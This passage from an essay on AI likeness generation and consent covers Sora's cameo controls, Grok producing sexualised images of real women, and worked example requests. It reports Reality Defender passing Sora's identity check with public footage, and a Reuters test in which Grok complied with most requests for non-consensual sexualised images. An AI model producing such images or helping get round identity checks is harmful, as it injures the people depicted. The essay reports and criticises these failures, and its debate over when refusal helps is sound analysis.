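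Another weakness was Sora's identity check, which required users to record themselves before creating a cameo. Reality Defender, a company that sells deepfake detection, reported that it had passed this check within 24 hours of the launch by using public footage of well-known people.

By March 2026, OpenAI had renamed cameos "characters" (*Creating with Sora safely*, 2026). People could decide who used their character, withdraw access at any time, and see every video containing it, including other users' drafts. These controls came close to the consent that Danaher and Nyholm ask for in their principle on duplicates. OpenAI also blocked depictions of public figures who had not created a character.

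OpenAI had begun to let Sora users animate photographs of family and friends if they declared that those people had consented. Since the company had only the user's word for this, it applied stricter limits to these videos than to characters. OpenAI closed Sora on 26 April 2026, so nobody can use these controls now. Its general usage policies and service terms still apply to its other image, video and voice tools.

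### Grok and the pictures of women in bikinis

Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to alter photographs of real people to show them in bikinis or lingerie. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that the targets included private individuals and public figures, and that Grok produced tens of thousands of sexualised images of women and girls. The deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh estimated the rate at about 6,700 suggestive or revealing images an hour, according to The Decoder.

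On 9 January xAI restricted image generation on X to paying subscribers. The company had those users' card details and could in theory identify them more easily, but regulators and victims said this did not solve the problem (Fortune, 2026). They were right, because paying for a subscription does not give a user the consent of the person in the photograph.

Several governments threatened or imposed bans, and California opened an investigation on 14 January. The company at first answered journalists' questions only with the words "legacy media lies", AP reported. Later on 14 January, X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit images of real people into revealing clothing, for any user. It also said it would block users from generating such images in places where they are illegal, according to DW. The American Bazaar noted that Grok was still producing sexualised images privately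 until the announcement, and that xAI did not name those places.

Reports disagree about how widely the new rules applied. AP described the ban on editing as applying only where such images are illegal, whereas Bloomberg Government's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) described a block for everyone on X. The company's own statement supports Bloomberg Government's account of the editing ban, and applies location-based limits only to generating new images.

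Reuters then tested whether Grok followed the rules. Nine reporters uploaded clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked for sexualised versions, often adding that the person had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43 later that month. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama refused identical or very similar requests. The sample was small, but Grok failed a clear test of the rule, since the requests often stated that the person had not consented.

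The January rules depend on what the person depicted is wearing and where the user is, not on whether that person consents. Even if Grok had followed the rules perfectly, a woman could not have stopped a stranger from placing her, fully dressed, in a scene she found degrading, and she could not have used Grok to see herself in a swimsuit. A user in another country might still have been able to generate an image of her that the law in her own country prohibited.

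Since May 2026, the US Take It Down Act has required platforms to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-made ones, within 48 hours of a valid request, but the victim has to find the image first.

### The person who is not in the conversation

When a user asks a model for a picture of someone, the model generally has only the user's word for what that person would want. The person depicted doesn't know about the request, and the model can't contact her to check. A doctor, by contrast, can usually speak to the patient, and a judge hears from both sides.

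A user's claim that the person depicted will benefit is much weaker evidence than a claim that she agreed. Consent is a past event that may have left a signed form, a recording or a message, and a user who invents it is lying. A claim of benefit is a prediction that also depends on her values, so a user can sincerely believe that his shy colleague will love being the star of a video and be wrong.

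The model therefore has to respond in a way that works for everyone who might send the same words, an approach Anthropic recommends in Claude's constitution. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people ask for a clone of a friend's voice and all say the friend agreed, but only 980 are honest and the other 20 are planning fraud. A refusal does 1 unit of harm to an honest user, and each fraud does 200 units. Refusing everyone would do 980 units of harm to honest users and prevent 4,000 units of harm from fraud.

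But if 16 of the fraudsters would simply use another tool, refusing prevents only 800 units of harm and does more harm than it prevents. A better option is to ask each friend for a short live recording. If this sets honest users back a tenth of a unit each, or 98 units in total, and stops the fraudsters from using this service, it is better than refusing everyone under either assumption. It also gets the friend's actual consent, which neither refusing nor trusting the user would do.

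The model usually can't arrange such a check, but the company can. The company can also see patterns across many requests and receive complaints from the people depicted. A model can reasonably rely on these safeguards when little is at stake, but less so when one image could do serious damage before anyone complains.

OpenAI's 2025 instruction not to question users about their intent is understandable, because users can lie. Asking whether the person depicted has agreed would still do some good. Many honest users will not have thought about it, and some will then ask that person.

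### Strict rules and what they cost

*Forgiveness Before Permission*, an article on the University of Miami Law Review's website, makes a strong case for requiring permission first. It argues that when a company releases a tool and deals with objections later, individuals and estates have to search the internet for misuse and request its removal. That burden falls on people who gained nothing from the tool. Strict permission rules still let people who want exposure volunteer their likeness, as the boxer and influencer Jake Paul did for Sora.

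However, if a company requires express consent for every realistic depiction, a president can block satire of himself, a history teacher can't show her class a reconstruction of a speech that nobody filmed, and a reporter can't illustrate how a scam video worked. American courts protect much of this expression whether or not the subject consented, so a company that strictly enforces its terms may forbid what the law allows.

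Refusals can also protect nobody. If a model refuses to write a short story in which the prime minister gets stuck in a lift, the prime minister is no better off, since any writer could produce the story in an afternoon. Refusing to summarise a public figure's published speeches because they contain her name doesn't protect her either. Such refusals also lead users to see the rules as arbitrary, which makes the justified rules harder to defend.

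Bernice King's reply shows the limits of the free-speech argument. Much of what people made with Sora was neither history nor satire, and a rule written for teachers and comedians also covers people who only want to see a dead man do something silly. But a company can't easily write a filter that blocks videos for being pointless, and few people would want one.

The best compromise is probably to require consent for realistic copies of a face or voice, except in clearly disclosed satire, reporting and history, and to judge text mainly by whether it deceives or harasses. A stricter rule makes sense for realistic copies because viewers take them as evidence of what a person did or said. The exception will sometimes fail because anyone can crop out a label, so companies should put the disclosure inside the picture or recording.

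### Five requests

Suppose a bakery owner asks an AI model for a video in which a famous marathon runner praises his bread. He tells the model that she will look wonderful and gain new fans. She never praised the bread, and he wants customers to believe she did, so the video would break the rules on both consent and deception. The benefit to her doesn't change this, just as a flattering portrait didn't excuse the insurer that used Paolo Pavesich's photograph. The model should refuse and could offer to draft a letter to her agent.

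The next user wants to play a message in her friend Tom's cloned voice at his sister's birthday party. The surprise is for the sister, so the user can ask Tom without spoiling it, and his answer should decide whether she plays the message. Her belief that he would find it funny is a reason to expect him to agree, but it doesn't replace his consent. If he agrees, he can record the few seconds of speech that a careful service would require. He might instead record the message himself.

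If the surprise were for Tom, a private joke among close friends would be much like the birthday song in the grandmother's cloned voice, and his likely enjoyment could count in its favour. A commercial service still has good reason to refuse, because it can't tell his friends from someone who wants to impersonate him on the phone to his bank.

Benefit matters far more when a patient can no longer speak. In July 2024 Jennifer Wexton, a member of the US Congress with a degenerative brain disease, addressed the House in a voice that ElevenLabs had made from recordings of her old speeches. Patients like her can usually still agree by typing, nodding or moving their eyes, and their consent should decide whether anyone makes a clone of their voice. But a check that requires the speaker to read a sentence aloud excludes them. The benefit to them is a strong reason for a company to accept other evidence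 of consent, such as a video of the patient agreeing in front of a speech therapist.

If the patient can't communicate a decision at all, someone with legal authority has to decide for him and should treat the likely benefit to him as one of the main considerations. But a clone can restore only the sound of his voice, and if he can't choose the words, his relatives would be choosing them for him.

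Suppose a comedian asks a model for a sketch in which the head of government tries to assemble a wardrobe and blames the opposition for the missing screws. The politician's consent is irrelevant, because satire would have little value if it needed its target's approval. The test is whether anyone could mistake the sketch for a real event. The model should write it, and Anthropic's policy allows it if it is clearly disclosed as satire.

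A realistic video of the same sketch would break OpenAI's service terms as written, although a cartoon version might be acceptable. That seems too strict if the video is clearly labeled throughout. A ban would be reasonable for a fake announcement that polling stations had closed early, even if its maker called it a joke. Whether the politician benefits is irrelevant, since good satire may well lose him votes.

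The last user says he is worried about a former girlfriend and asks an AI agent to collect her posts from several websites and work out her moods, her habits and where she spends her evenings, "to help her". She has not agreed to this, and a stalker would word the request the same way. OpenAI prohibits profiling people's private or sensitive information without their authorisation. Anthropic's *Using agents according to our usage policy* also rules out tracking people's online behaviour without notice or consent, and building profiles from their personal circumstances.

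The model should give his good intentions almost no weight, because it can't confirm them and someone with bad intentions could use the profile to harm her. Samaritans had much better evidence of good intentions when it launched Radar, and many of the people it wanted to help still objected. If he shows the model evidence of a real emergency, such as a post in which she says she plans to kill herself tonight, it should help him contact the emergency services or someone close to her. That would require only the post and perhaps an address he already knows, not a record of where she spends her evenings.
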